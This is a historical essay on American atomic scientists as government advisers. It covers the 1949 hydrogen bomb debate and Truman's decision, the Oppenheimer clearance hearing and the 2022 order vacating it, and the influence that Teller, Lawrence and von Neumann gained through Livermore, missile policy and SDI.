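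McMahon told Teller that the GAC's report made him sick. On 21 November he sent Truman a 5,000-word letter attacking it. He saw "no moral dividing line" between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage. This was a good objection, since the GAC had called the Super a weapon of genocide and recommended studying how to make more fissionable material on the same day. Strauss had already made a similar point to the other commissioners. The committee could answer that an air force could aim fission bombs at military targets, while a Super would always kill civilians over a huge area. But American war plans already relied on dropping fission bombs on cities.

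Strauss wrote to Truman separately, urging him to order the Super "at the highest priority". The Joint Chiefs advised that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They wanted to know quickly whether the bomb was feasible, but they did not ask for a crash programme.

On 18 November Truman had referred the question to a special committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Its staff did a poor job of examining the Super's military value. Paul Fine, an AEC physicist, calculated that unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would damage scarcely more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. Manley and Smyth complained that the Defense Department had full access to the AEC's technical information but gave almost no military estimates in return.

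The GAC reviewed its position in early December, and no member changed his mind. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a detailed criticism of its views. Lilienthal wanted to let Oppenheimer and the committee see this paper, but Truman ruled that it was confidential advice to the president. Bradley had meanwhile presented the paper's contents to McMahon's committee, at a hearing with no one from the GAC. The scientists' opponents could therefore answer the GAC's report without the GAC being able to read their reply.

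Acheson tried harder than the others to hear the opposing side. Arneson recalled that Acheson talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal but was not persuaded. Arneson and his colleagues at the State Department already agreed that "there really wasn't any choice", because the Soviet Union would not hold back if the United States did. Arneson was speaking forty years later, and people often remember a decision as more inevitable than it felt, but his own study paper of January 1950 had reached much the same conclusion.

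By then the argument was public. Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the Army's bill in 1945, had mentioned the Super on television while complaining about scientists who leaked secrets. On 27 January Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes in 1945, spoke in favour of the weapon. When congressmen questioned the AEC's commissioners that day, neither Smyth nor Pike would say he still opposed it.

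### Truman's decision

The special committee met on the morning of 31 January 1950 and agreed to recommend going ahead. Louis Johnson had Acheson remove a clause that would have put off any decision on production until tests showed the weapon could work. Lilienthal argued that the government should first re-examine its reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson found little to disagree with, but thought pressure from Congress was too great to delay.

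The three men went straight to the White House. They entered Truman's office at about 12.35 and left before 12.45. In a widely repeated version of the meeting, Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and told the committee to proceed. Hewlett and Duncan record no question from him. In their account, he said that the United States should never use such weapons but that Soviet behaviour left it no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to explain his dissent, Truman interrupted, saying that a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not spoken out.

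In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that he had told the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. His written instructions also gave the Defense Department an equal part in setting the scale and rate of the work, according to Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. The AEC had previously made such decisions itself, after consulting the military. Truman also ordered the review of national strategy that Lilienthal had wanted, but it would follow the decision on the bomb. The review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which supported a large military build-up. The New York Review of Books reports that Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort on the Super in early March.

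The GAC happened to be meeting in Washington on 31 January, and Lilienthal brought the news that afternoon. Some members thought they should resign. He asked them not to resign so soon that it would look like a protest. They also had to keep silent while everyone else discussed the bomb.

The committee's technical doubts were sound. In August 1950 Los Alamos still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible, according to its *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), a report that the GAC's inquiries had helped prompt. The bomb that worked in 1952 used a new design that Ulam and Teller found in 1951. The committee judged the Soviet Union less well. It had thought a Soviet Super within a decade by no means certain, but Soviet physicists were already working on thermonuclear weapons and tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York,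 the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, nevertheless judged the committee's opposition basically correct.

### Gilpin's three schools

In a 1962 book, the political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted the atomic scientists into three schools, which the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises. The control school, which began with the Franck Report, put its hopes in international agreements with effective safeguards. The finite containment school accepted that the United States needed atomic bombs to contain the Soviet Union, but doubted that it needed ever more powerful ones. The infinite containment school, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought that an arms race was unavoidable until the two sides settled their political differences, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead.

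Gilpin dates the scientists' first major split to the hydrogen bomb debate. They had disagreed before, over a demonstration of the bomb in 1945 and over the May–Johnson bill. But in 1949 both camps had access to high officials, and they disagreed about whether to build a weapon at all. Most of the GAC belonged to the finite containment school, which explains how the committee could recommend battlefield atomic weapons and oppose the Super in the same report. Many in the infinite school wanted to declassify nuclear secrets, provided the peaceful nations were united or strong enough to enforce peace.

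Gilpin thought governments got the best advice by having scientists with opposing political views debate one another. Truman's government had such scientists in 1949 but never arranged a debate between them. Teller did not address the GAC in October, and Oppenheimer was not at McMahon's hearing in January.

### Why the committee lost

One explanation is that advisers lose when they oppose what officials see as a security need. The AEC had readily taken the committee's advice when it led to better bombs, but Truman rejected the committee's advice to forgo one. His remarks on 31 January fit this explanation, as does the State Department's early agreement that there was no choice. Officials were afraid of being without a weapon that the Soviet Union might have, and arguing that the Super was not very useful did little to relieve that fear. This need was not an ordinary military requirement.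 Manley maintained that before the Soviet test the military had seen no use for a superweapon. Two days after Truman's decision, Robert LeBaron, the Defense Department's chief atomic official, told the AEC that the services had still not established a requirement for it.

The other explanation is that the GAC lost because rival experts gave officials a choice, but those experts mattered more to how the question reached Truman than to what he decided. Strauss got the question to Truman, Lawrence tried to get the Joint Chiefs to ask for the weapon, and Teller convinced visiting congressmen that it was feasible. Without them Truman would probably have heard about the Super later, and from people who disliked it. But officials did not need Teller to tell them that the bomb would probably work, because the GAC had put the chances at better than even, and they could see without a physicist's help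 that Stalin might want one.

The Soviet threat therefore seems to explain Truman's decision better than the rival experts do, although the experts seem to better explain how soon he made it. The GAC's resistance did gain some time. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the AEC had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the larger questions. But Smyth said the wait had not seriously delayed the work at Los Alamos, and Truman's order in March ended the more cautious pace that the Joint Chiefs had been willing to accept.

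The members of the GAC could not stop the hydrogen bomb by refusing to work on it, because Truman had other experts to turn to. In November 1949 the commissioners had warned him that an all-out programme would need the support of the scientific community, and doubted that he would get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. Refusal had worked in 1943, when Rabi and Bacher made the Army give way over uniforms because Oppenheimer could not easily do without them, and in October 1949 Bethe refused to join Teller's project. But Teller and Lawrence were eager to start, and Ulam's group at Los Alamos had been studying the problem since 1947.

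## Withdrawing a clearance: the Oppenheimer case

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 lost the argument but kept their security clearances. The government suspended Oppenheimer's in December 1953 and refused in June 1954 to restore it.

An adviser on atomic weapons needs a clearance to read the reports, attend the meetings and discuss secret matters with the officials he advises. Without one, his knowledge goes out of date. He can still write articles, but readers have reason to think that people with access to the secrets know better. A government can therefore end his role as an adviser by withdrawing his clearance, without having to answer his arguments.

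The law made it fairly easy to withdraw a clearance. The Atomic Energy Act told the AEC to judge a person's character and associations as well as his loyalty, so the commission did not have to show that he had committed a crime or leaked anything. In April 1953 President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10450, which allowed the government to employ someone only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so a doubt was now enough to exclude an adviser.

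Oppenheimer knew how much an adviser depends on access to secret information. In July 1953, five months before he lost his own access, he published an essay complaining that two men had publicly doubted the evidence of Soviet atomic progress. The online chronology *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, which reprints part of the essay, identifies them as Lawrence and Groves. Neither man still worked for an agency that dealt with the question, so neither had seen the evidence, and Oppenheimer called "their public counsel wrong".

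### What influence he had left

After Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman of the GAC, but Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, refused, according to Partisan Review's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954). Oppenheimer's term on the committee ended in 1952. That year he chaired a State Department panel on disarmament, which urged the government to postpone its first test of a hydrogen device, but the government held the test that autumn. By 1953 a consultancy was his "one remaining link" with the AEC, according to the American Physical Society's *Oppenheimer's Security Clearance Revoked*. Dean renewed it in June 1953 for another year.

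On this evidence, Oppenheimer had lost most of his influence before the government suspended his clearance, but his advice was still making him enemies. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, a study that recommended defending Western Europe with many small fission weapons instead of relying only on large thermonuclear bombs. In 1952 he played a minor part in another study, which recommended early-warning radar and other defences against atomic attack. Both studies angered the Air Force, which wanted money for long-range bombers and the biggest bombs.

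Oppenheimer had also caught the new president's attention. Early in 1953 Eisenhower read the disarmament panel's report, which called for candour with the public about the arms race. He liked it and told reporters that Americans needed more information. The chronology presents this as one more reason why Oppenheimer's opponents wanted to remove him. This inference is plausible, because Oppenheimer could still interest a president in an idea even though he could no longer do much about weapons programmes.

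### Strauss, Borden and the "blank wall"

Lewis Strauss, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner, also had a personal grievance against Oppenheimer. In 1949 Strauss had told Congress that radioactive isotopes sent abroad might help foreign armies. Oppenheimer made fun of the idea at a hearing, rating isotopes as far less important than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. In 1953 Eisenhower appointed Strauss his adviser on atomic energy and then chairman of the AEC. Strauss told Eisenhower he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme. He took steps towards a new security investigation of Oppenheimer four days after becoming chairman, according to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954).

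Others had considered investigating Oppenheimer and held back. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for communists in government, consulted FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, who warned him that the case would need a lot of preparation. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy feared making Oppenheimer a martyr and upsetting other scientists. It also recognised that the FBI had probably obtained much of its evidence illegally.

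William Borden, a former executive director of the Joint Committee, forced a decision on Oppenheimer's clearance. He had studied Oppenheimer's security file since 1950, and on 7 November 1953 he wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. His evidence included Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. An AEC security official called the allegations "a rehash of old stuff".

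Eisenhower heard about the letter on 2 December. The next day he ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information, though he had not concluded that Oppenheimer was a spy. Eisenhower's attorney general had just accused Truman of protecting a spy, and some of Eisenhower's staff worried that McCarthy would soon accuse him of the same thing.

Oppenheimer, who was in Europe at the time, did not learn of the order until 21 December, when Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, by then the AEC's general manager, showed him a list of charges. They hoped he would resign quietly and gave him less than a day to decide. He refused, writing that to resign would be to agree that he was unfit to serve the government.

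Strauss could more easily have stopped using Oppenheimer's advice by letting the consultancy expire the following June, but The New York Review of Books reports that he declined to do so. In March Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, was still trying to avoid a hearing, and the two sides discussed restoring the clearance but not consulting Oppenheimer until it ran out. Strauss and Nichols would not agree. A quiet lapse carried some risk for the administration, because McCarthy could have found out and accused Eisenhower of a cover-up.

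### The charges

*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953) set out the charges on 23 December. There were 24 by the usual count, and all but one concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing connections and how he had dealt with security officers. Some look trivial, such as his membership in 1938 of the western council of the Consumers Union, which a congressional committee later labelled a communist front. Others were more substantial. His wife and a former fiancée had belonged to the Communist Party, and he had known several of its officials.

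The most serious charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. Early in 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that George Eltenton, a scientist, could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but reported nothing until August, when he told Colonel Boris Pash, an Army intelligence officer, about Eltenton. He said that an intermediary had approached three people, but refused to name the intermediary. He identified Chevalier in December, when Groves ordered him to.

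The last charge was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. Nichols later wrote that he was unhappy about including this charge and considered Oppenheimer loyal. The charge changed the nature of the case, because the AEC was now investigating advice it had requested. The dispute over hydrogen bomb policy takes up about two-thirds of the transcript, according to an estimate in Partisan Review's essay.

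### The hearing

A three-man Personnel Security Board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, chaired it, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. Gray called the hearing "an inquiry and not ... a trial", according to Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), an edition of the transcript. But Strauss had picked the board himself and hired Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer, to present the AEC's case. Before the hearing, Robb spent a week going through the government's files with the board members, without Oppenheimer's lawyers. Gray was passing Robb damaging information about Oppenheimer a week before the hearing, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*.

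The clearance system also hampered the defence. Garrison at first decided not to apply for a clearance, then requested one on 26 March. Nichols replied that there was no time for the background check, although Robb had received his clearance in eight days. The AEC withheld documents from Garrison because they were secret, but Robb could have some of them declassified on the spot and use them to cross-examine witnesses. Oppenheimer therefore had to answer questions about eleven-year-old conversations without first seeing the government's record of them.

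Strauss, one of the five commissioners who would decide the case, also knew what the defence was planning. At his request, the FBI tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers. McMillan's *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2005), quoted in the online chronology, reports that an FBI official carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss later thanked the bureau for its "most helpful" coverage, which had given the AEC advance notice of Oppenheimer's moves.

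Forty witnesses testified. Bush, Conant, Fermi, Bethe and two former AEC chairmen were among those who supported Oppenheimer. Rabi said that Oppenheimer had given the country the atomic bomb, and asked whether it also wanted "mermaids". Rabi also pointed out that Oppenheimer was a consultant, so if the government did not want his advice, it could have stopped asking for it.

Groves defended his wartime choice of Oppenheimer but said he would not clear him under the 1954 rules. Robb showed Teller a file of unfavourable material on Oppenheimer just before Teller testified. Teller said he thought Oppenheimer was loyal, but he found many of his actions hard to understand and wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He added that if the question was about wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant the clearance. So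 he was asking the board to judge Oppenheimer's advice, which a security hearing was not supposed to do.

Oppenheimer was a poor witness in his own defence. When Robb asked why he had made up the story of three approaches, he replied, "Because I was an idiot."

### The same result for different reasons

On 27 May the board recommended, by two votes to one, that the AEC not restore the clearance. The majority, Gray and Morgan, had found no evidence of disloyalty and credited Oppenheimer with an unusual ability to keep secrets. They rejected the charge that he had refused to cooperate on the hydrogen bomb, but complained that the project would have moved faster if he had supported it "enthusiastically". According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, they thought the sensible course might have been simply not to use him as a consultant, but the regulations obliged them to give an answer.

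Evans wrote in dissent that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb". His first draft was so weak that Gray feared it would discredit the whole proceeding and asked Robb to rewrite it, according to the notes for chapter eighteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

The board's remarks about enthusiasm caused an outcry. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program". In his own recommendation to the commissioners on 12 June, Nichols insisted that the case did not rest on Oppenheimer's opinions and moved the emphasis to his truthfulness. Oppenheimer's lawyers did not see Nichols's recommendation until the AEC published it.

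The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced on 29 June, a day before the consultancy expired, that it had voted four to one to deny the clearance. Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, agreed with the result for different reasons, and Smyth (1954) dissented.

| | Loyalty | Hydrogen bomb | Main reason |
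|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan | Loyal and discreet | His lack of enthusiasm had affected national security | They could not find that a clearance would be "clearly consistent" with security |
| Evans (dissent) | Loyal | He did not hinder it | The government had known nearly all of this when it cleared him before |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell | No finding of disloyalty | He was entitled to his opinion | "Fundamental defects" of character, and continuing association with communists |
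| Murray | Disloyal, in the sense of disobeying security rules | Mistaken, but no ground for denying a clearance | Forbidden associations and poor cooperation with security officers |
| Smyth (dissent) | Loyal | The evidence did not support the charges | He had never revealed a secret |

Most of the commissioners claimed that the Gray board had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This is hard to believe, since Gray and Morgan had written that they could not dismiss his part in the hydrogen bomb's development, whatever his motives. The commissioners also returned to the subject indirectly in their own opinion, citing Oppenheimer's failure to tell the AEC about Seaborg's letter on the Super as one of six examples of bad character.

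Murray wrote the clearest defence of dissent in the case, arguing that the government "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm" and may not punish anyone for sincere moral objections to its policies. Yet he was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. His distinction between dissent and breaches of the security rules could give scientists little reassurance, since Oppenheimer's opponents had looked for breaches largely because they disliked his advice.

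### Did the Chevalier affair justify the decision?

The government did have a serious argument. Oppenheimer swore in 1954 that what he told Pash was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The Atomic Energy Commission reasoned that either he had lied to a federal officer in 1943, which was a crime, or he was committing perjury in 1954. Nichols thought perjury more likely. He asked why a man who wanted to protect an innocent friend would invent a story that made the friend look much guiltier. Oppenheimer admitted that his silence had impeded an espionage investigation. He had also stayed in touch with Chevalier and dined with him in Paris in December 1953.

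Smyth called the affair "inexcusable". But it had happened eleven years earlier, Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since, and he had told the FBI in 1946 that the story was false. He admitted this again at the hearing, before Robb produced the recording. Smyth believed that character and associations mattered only if they made someone more likely to reveal secrets. After years of surveillance, the government had no evidence that Oppenheimer had ever revealed one.

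The affair justified some doubt about Oppenheimer's honesty with security officers, and a strict official could reasonably have refused him a clearance in 1947. But it does not explain why the government acted in 1953. In July 1943 Groves had ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, whatever his file contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves kept him on after learning about Chevalier, and the AEC voted unanimously to clear him in 1947. The hearing added details, such as the full extent of his lie to Pash, but the larger changes by 1953 were a stricter rule, a hostile AEC chairman and a government that no longer needed him.

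### The effects on advice and dissent

When the commissioners voted, Oppenheimer's consultancy had one day left and he had been without access since December, so the vote mainly damaged his reputation. Officials who wanted his advice would now have to explain to Congress why they were consulting him despite a formal finding against his character. He never worked for the government again, though he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Strauss was president of the trustees.

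The AEC also published the 992-page transcript, which anyone could buy for a few dollars, although Gray had repeatedly promised witnesses that their testimony would be confidential. Scientists had spoken candidly about secret policy and about one another. A lawyer who had worked on the case for the AEC later wrote that Strauss published the transcript to bring wavering commissioners into line, after a listening device picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that publication would badly damage him. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that three members of the Joint Committee had criticised the release.

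Scientists protested at once. In a statement printed by the American Institute of Physics, the council of the American Physical Society said it was "deeply perturbed" that the board had recommended against Oppenheimer while attesting to his loyalty and discretion. Time reported that many of the scientists who testified believed they might come under suspicion too.

These protests are good evidence that scientists were alarmed, but weaker evidence that they stopped advising the government. Some of Oppenheimer's defenders continued to advise it, and by 1957 scientists again had a committee in the White House. The common claim that scientists offered only narrow technical opinions after 1954 is therefore too strong. Still, the case may have discouraged more dissent than historians can show, because scientists who keep their doubts to themselves usually leave no record of them.

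The effect on recruitment to the weapons laboratories is even less certain. Many physicists shunned Teller for his testimony, which may have made it harder to recruit for Livermore, the laboratory he had helped to found in 1952, but their anger is much better documented than any shortage of staff. Officials clearly worried about losing scientists' goodwill. Eisenhower's press secretary wrote in his diary that the administration had to handle the case so that "all our scientists are not made out to be Reds". This worry made officials more careful about how they removed Oppenheimer but did not stop them.

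### The Fermi Award and the 2022 order

In 1963 President Kennedy decided to give Oppenheimer the Enrico Fermi Award, the AEC's highest honour. Lyndon Johnson presented it that December, after Kennedy's assassination. The award was a public gesture of reconciliation, but Oppenheimer did not get his clearance back before he died in 1967.

On 16 December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited much of the AEC's work, vacated the 1954 decision. She wrote in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the AEC had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". Her order found that these failures were material to the fairness of the case. According to *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022), the order also attributed the decision to the desire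 of the AEC's political leaders to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy".

Granholm did not rule on the merits of the case, so she did not decide which of Oppenheimer's accounts of the Chevalier affair was true or whether a fair board would have cleared him.

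## Weapons scientists whose influence grew

While Oppenheimer was losing his role as an adviser, other veterans of the Manhattan Project were gaining influence. Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller obtained a second weapons laboratory, and in 1957 they met Eisenhower to discuss nuclear testing. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, chaired a committee on long-range missiles and then became an AEC commissioner. These men kept building weapons and mostly advised the government to build more. If building a technology gives scientists influence over policy, their careers should show it most clearly.

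### How Livermore began

After Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, Teller complained that Los Alamos was working on it too slowly and needed a competitor. The AEC turned him down, so he took his case to the Pentagon and to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Air Force endorsed a second laboratory in late 1951, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998), and by March 1952 Teller had so many allies that the AEC gave in.

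Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, considers this traditional story partisan and incomplete, though not exactly wrong. Hacker, the laboratory's own historian, gives Lawrence more of the credit. In 1950 Lawrence had persuaded the AEC to pay for an enormous particle accelerator to make tritium and plutonium. It was too big for Berkeley, so the AEC put it on an abandoned naval air station at Livermore, forty miles away. Herbert York, a former student of Lawrence's, used the same site to prepare instruments for a 1951 weapons test in the Pacific. The accelerator was a failure. Prospectors found plenty of uranium on the Colorado Plateau, new reactors could make plutonium much more cheaply, and the AEC ended the project in August 1952. But the AEC now had a site and a team of young physicists who had done well at the test.

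In December 1951 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, asked Lawrence about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence sent York to sound out Teller and the idea's other supporters. York's first formal plan called for a staff of 81, mainly to make measurements for Los Alamos. This plan was much easier to accept than a full-scale rival at an unknown site. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the two leading opponents, both later testified that the offer had helped to change their minds. The laboratory opened at Livermore on 2 September 1952 with 123 people and a budget of $600,000.

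Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) also doubts that a briefing by Teller at the Pentagon created Livermore, and draws attention to David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who had known Lawrence since the war. Still, the AEC approved the laboratory after first refusing, and it probably would not have reconsidered in 1952 without Teller's campaign. By the test of influence, Teller succeeded, and he did so by finding officials who already wanted more work on the hydrogen bomb and could make it hard for the AEC to refuse.

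The new laboratory, Livermore, did badly at first. Its first test, in March 1953, left more than half of the bomb tower standing, according to Science & Technology Review (2002). By 1954 it nevertheless had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million, double the previous year's. Its patrons wanted a second source of weapons and were willing to wait for results.

### Von Neumann and the missile committee

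Von Neumann's influence came from a calculation about the weight of hydrogen bombs. In 1953 he and Teller told the Air Force that weapons designers would soon be able to make these bombs light enough for a missile of reasonable size. The Air Force's early plans for the Atlas, an intercontinental missile, assumed a heavy fission warhead that had to land within about 1,500 feet of its target. A hydrogen bomb would destroy a much larger area, so the missile could miss by two or three miles and still destroy the target.

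Trevor Gardner, a senior Air Force official, then set up a committee under von Neumann to review the missile programme. In February 1954 it reported that the United States could have intercontinental missiles in about six years if it reorganised the work and gave it enough priority. The Air Force made the Atlas missile its top priority within months, and Eisenhower gave it the highest national priority in September 1955. Eisenhower had nominated von Neumann to the AEC in autumn 1954, although von Neumann had testified for Oppenheimer that April. Von Neumann served as a commissioner until he died of cancer in February 1957.

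Government policy thus closely followed von Neumann's advice. But Gardner already wanted to speed up the missile when he chose the committee, and an analyst at RAND, the Air Force's research institute, reached nearly the same conclusions in the same month. The decision probably came sooner because von Neumann's reputation helped Gardner overcome generals who preferred bombers. Given the physics, the Air Force would likely have arrived at the same missile without von Neumann.

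Von Neumann's appointment to the AEC also suggests that the government did not punish everyone who defended Oppenheimer. Von Neumann thought Oppenheimer was loyal but had disagreed with him about the hydrogen bomb. Officials could forgive his defense of Oppenheimer because he shared their view of the bomb.

### Livermore's directors at the Pentagon

In 1958 Congress created a powerful Pentagon post, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, to oversee research and weapons development for all the armed services. Former Livermore directors held it for roughly its first fifteen years.

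| Scientist | Director of Livermore | Director of Defense Research and Engineering | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert York | 1952–1958 | 1958–1961 | Test-ban negotiator, 1979–1981 |
| Harold Brown | 1960–1961 | 1961–1965 | Secretary of the Air Force, then Secretary of Defense, 1977–1981 |
| John Foster | 1961–1965 | 1965–1973 | Industry executive and government adviser |

Teller, who directed the laboratory from 1958 to 1960, never held a comparable post. Unlike advisers, the other three could make decisions, but they served under a president who could dismiss them.

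A laboratory gave its leaders advantages that Oppenheimer's committee lacked. Its staff produced new designs every year, so officials had a reason to keep talking to its director. Its influence did not depend on a consultancy that officials could let lapse. It also had patrons who needed its weapons. The Navy, for example, needed a warhead for its Polaris submarine missile, which Teller championed, and designing that warhead was Livermore's breakthrough.

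The rivalry between the two laboratories, which helped Teller get a hearing, also let officials turn to one laboratory when the other was discouraging, and so left weapons scientists as a group with less say over what they built. In January 1958 Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, complained that the military would once "not have dreamed of telling Los Alamos" what size of bomb to make, but now sent instructions. He feared that his laboratory would "just become a factory for making atomic bombs". His letter appears in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*.

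### The "clean bomb" meeting of June 1957

By 1957 many people worried about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. At disarmament talks in London, the United States was proposing a temporary suspension of testing, and in mid-June the Soviet delegation offered one with monitoring posts. Lawrence and Teller feared that a ban would stop their work.

Most fallout comes from the fission of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb needs some fission to set it off, and designers often surrounded its fusion fuel with uranium to make the explosion more powerful. They could make a "clean" bomb, with much less fallout, by replacing this uranium with another material, such as lead.

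Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills, the head of Livermore's theoretical division, first described the clean bomb to the Joint Committee. Time's *The Clean Bomb* reported that Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman on the committee, told Strauss they hoped to see the president, and that Strauss took them to the White House on 24 June. They told Eisenhower that they knew how to make a superbomb with 95% less fallout, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and that they expected to do better with further tests. Eisenhower was interested enough to suggest sharing the method with "the other fellow". Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would be a bad idea.

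Two days later Eisenhower told reporters that scientists could produce "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. But according to Brotherhood of the Bomb, York calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, so it would not fit on the missiles then planned. Neutrons from any hydrogen bomb would also make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. Bradbury had warned that a cleaner bomb would be weaker, but Strauss ignored him. Livermore also had different priorities. In 1956 York had told the AEC that the laboratory was close to a small, light bomb for missiles that would be powerful but produce dramatically more fallout.

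The president's advisers did not all believe the scientists. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, heard their case and wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to change his position on a test ban. Eisenhower did not withdraw the American proposal in London. On 9 August he approved Hardtack, a large series of Pacific tests planned for 1958. Strauss (1957) recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that the president had not wanted to decide about Hardtack or the disarmament talks without hearing from Strauss. Strauss had wanted to continue testing all along, so Eisenhower would probably have approved the series without the meeting in June. The London talks collapsed in September, mainly because the two sides disagreed about what else a test suspension should be tied to.

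The meeting seems to have given Eisenhower a better reason for caution, because he could now defend testing as a way to save civilians from fallout. People abroad were harder to persuade. In July, a White House *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) reminded him of Khrushchev's remark that "it was a stupid thing to discuss clean atomic weapons".

Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, thought the meeting had done harm. On 29 October 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, he told Eisenhower that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been "a great mistake". He said the United States should have stopped testing before the Soviets tested their newest warhead. Eisenhower answered that he had seen the two men because the Joint Committee asked him to, and that he considered them eminent in their field. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum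 of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that he then asked whether the different groups of scientists respected one another. Eisenhower could not judge the physics himself, and until that autumn Strauss had largely decided which physicists he heard from.

That changed when Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists with a wider range of opinions into the White House. In March 1958 he was still promoting low-fallout weapons. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1958) announced that United Nations observers would be invited to watch one explode that summer, but the government later cancelled the demonstration. In August he offered to suspend testing from the end of October. At most, Lawrence and Teller had helped to delay a suspension by about 16 months, and Soviet terms and the Pentagon's objections could account for much of that. Lawrence went to Geneva in the summer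 of 1958 as a delegate to talks with Soviet scientists about detecting tests, and Bethe was surprised to find him willing to accept a ban. Lawrence fell ill there and died in August.

### The X-ray laser and Reagan's speech

Teller stayed at Livermore, and a generation later he found his most sympathetic president in Ronald Reagan. On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His call led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large research programme on defences against ballistic missiles.

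Teller's favourite idea for such a defence was the X-ray laser, which Livermore called Excalibur. A nuclear bomb would explode in space, and its energy would make thin rods emit intense beams of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed the device. The rods would be aimed at different targets, so one device could in theory destroy many missiles.

It is hard to trace Reagan's missile defence speech directly to Teller. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Reagan visited Teller at Livermore in 1967, as governor of California, and was reportedly very taken with what he heard. But by 1980 Reagan had learned about missile defence from several sources. Westwick (2008), in *Remembering Reagan and SDI*, finds that Teller was frustrated by his lack of personal access to the president until September 1982. Teller got a meeting after complaining on television that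 he never saw Reagan. He recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the meeting lasted less than half an hour and that he could "hardly" believe it made any difference. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, also attended, and the encyclopedia-style account *Project Excalibur* quotes him calling the meeting "a disaster".

Teller also had less direct routes to Reagan. Keyworth, a Los Alamos physicist who admired Teller, had appointed him to a task force. Early in 1983 the task force told Reagan that missile defence seemed technically feasible, according to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*. On 11 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the idea with the president. Admiral James Watkins, who had met Teller in January, was its strongest supporter among them. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, then led the drafting of the speech. Keyworth learned of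 the speech only five days beforehand, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*. Teller and other scientists came to the White House for dinner on the night of the speech, too late to change it.

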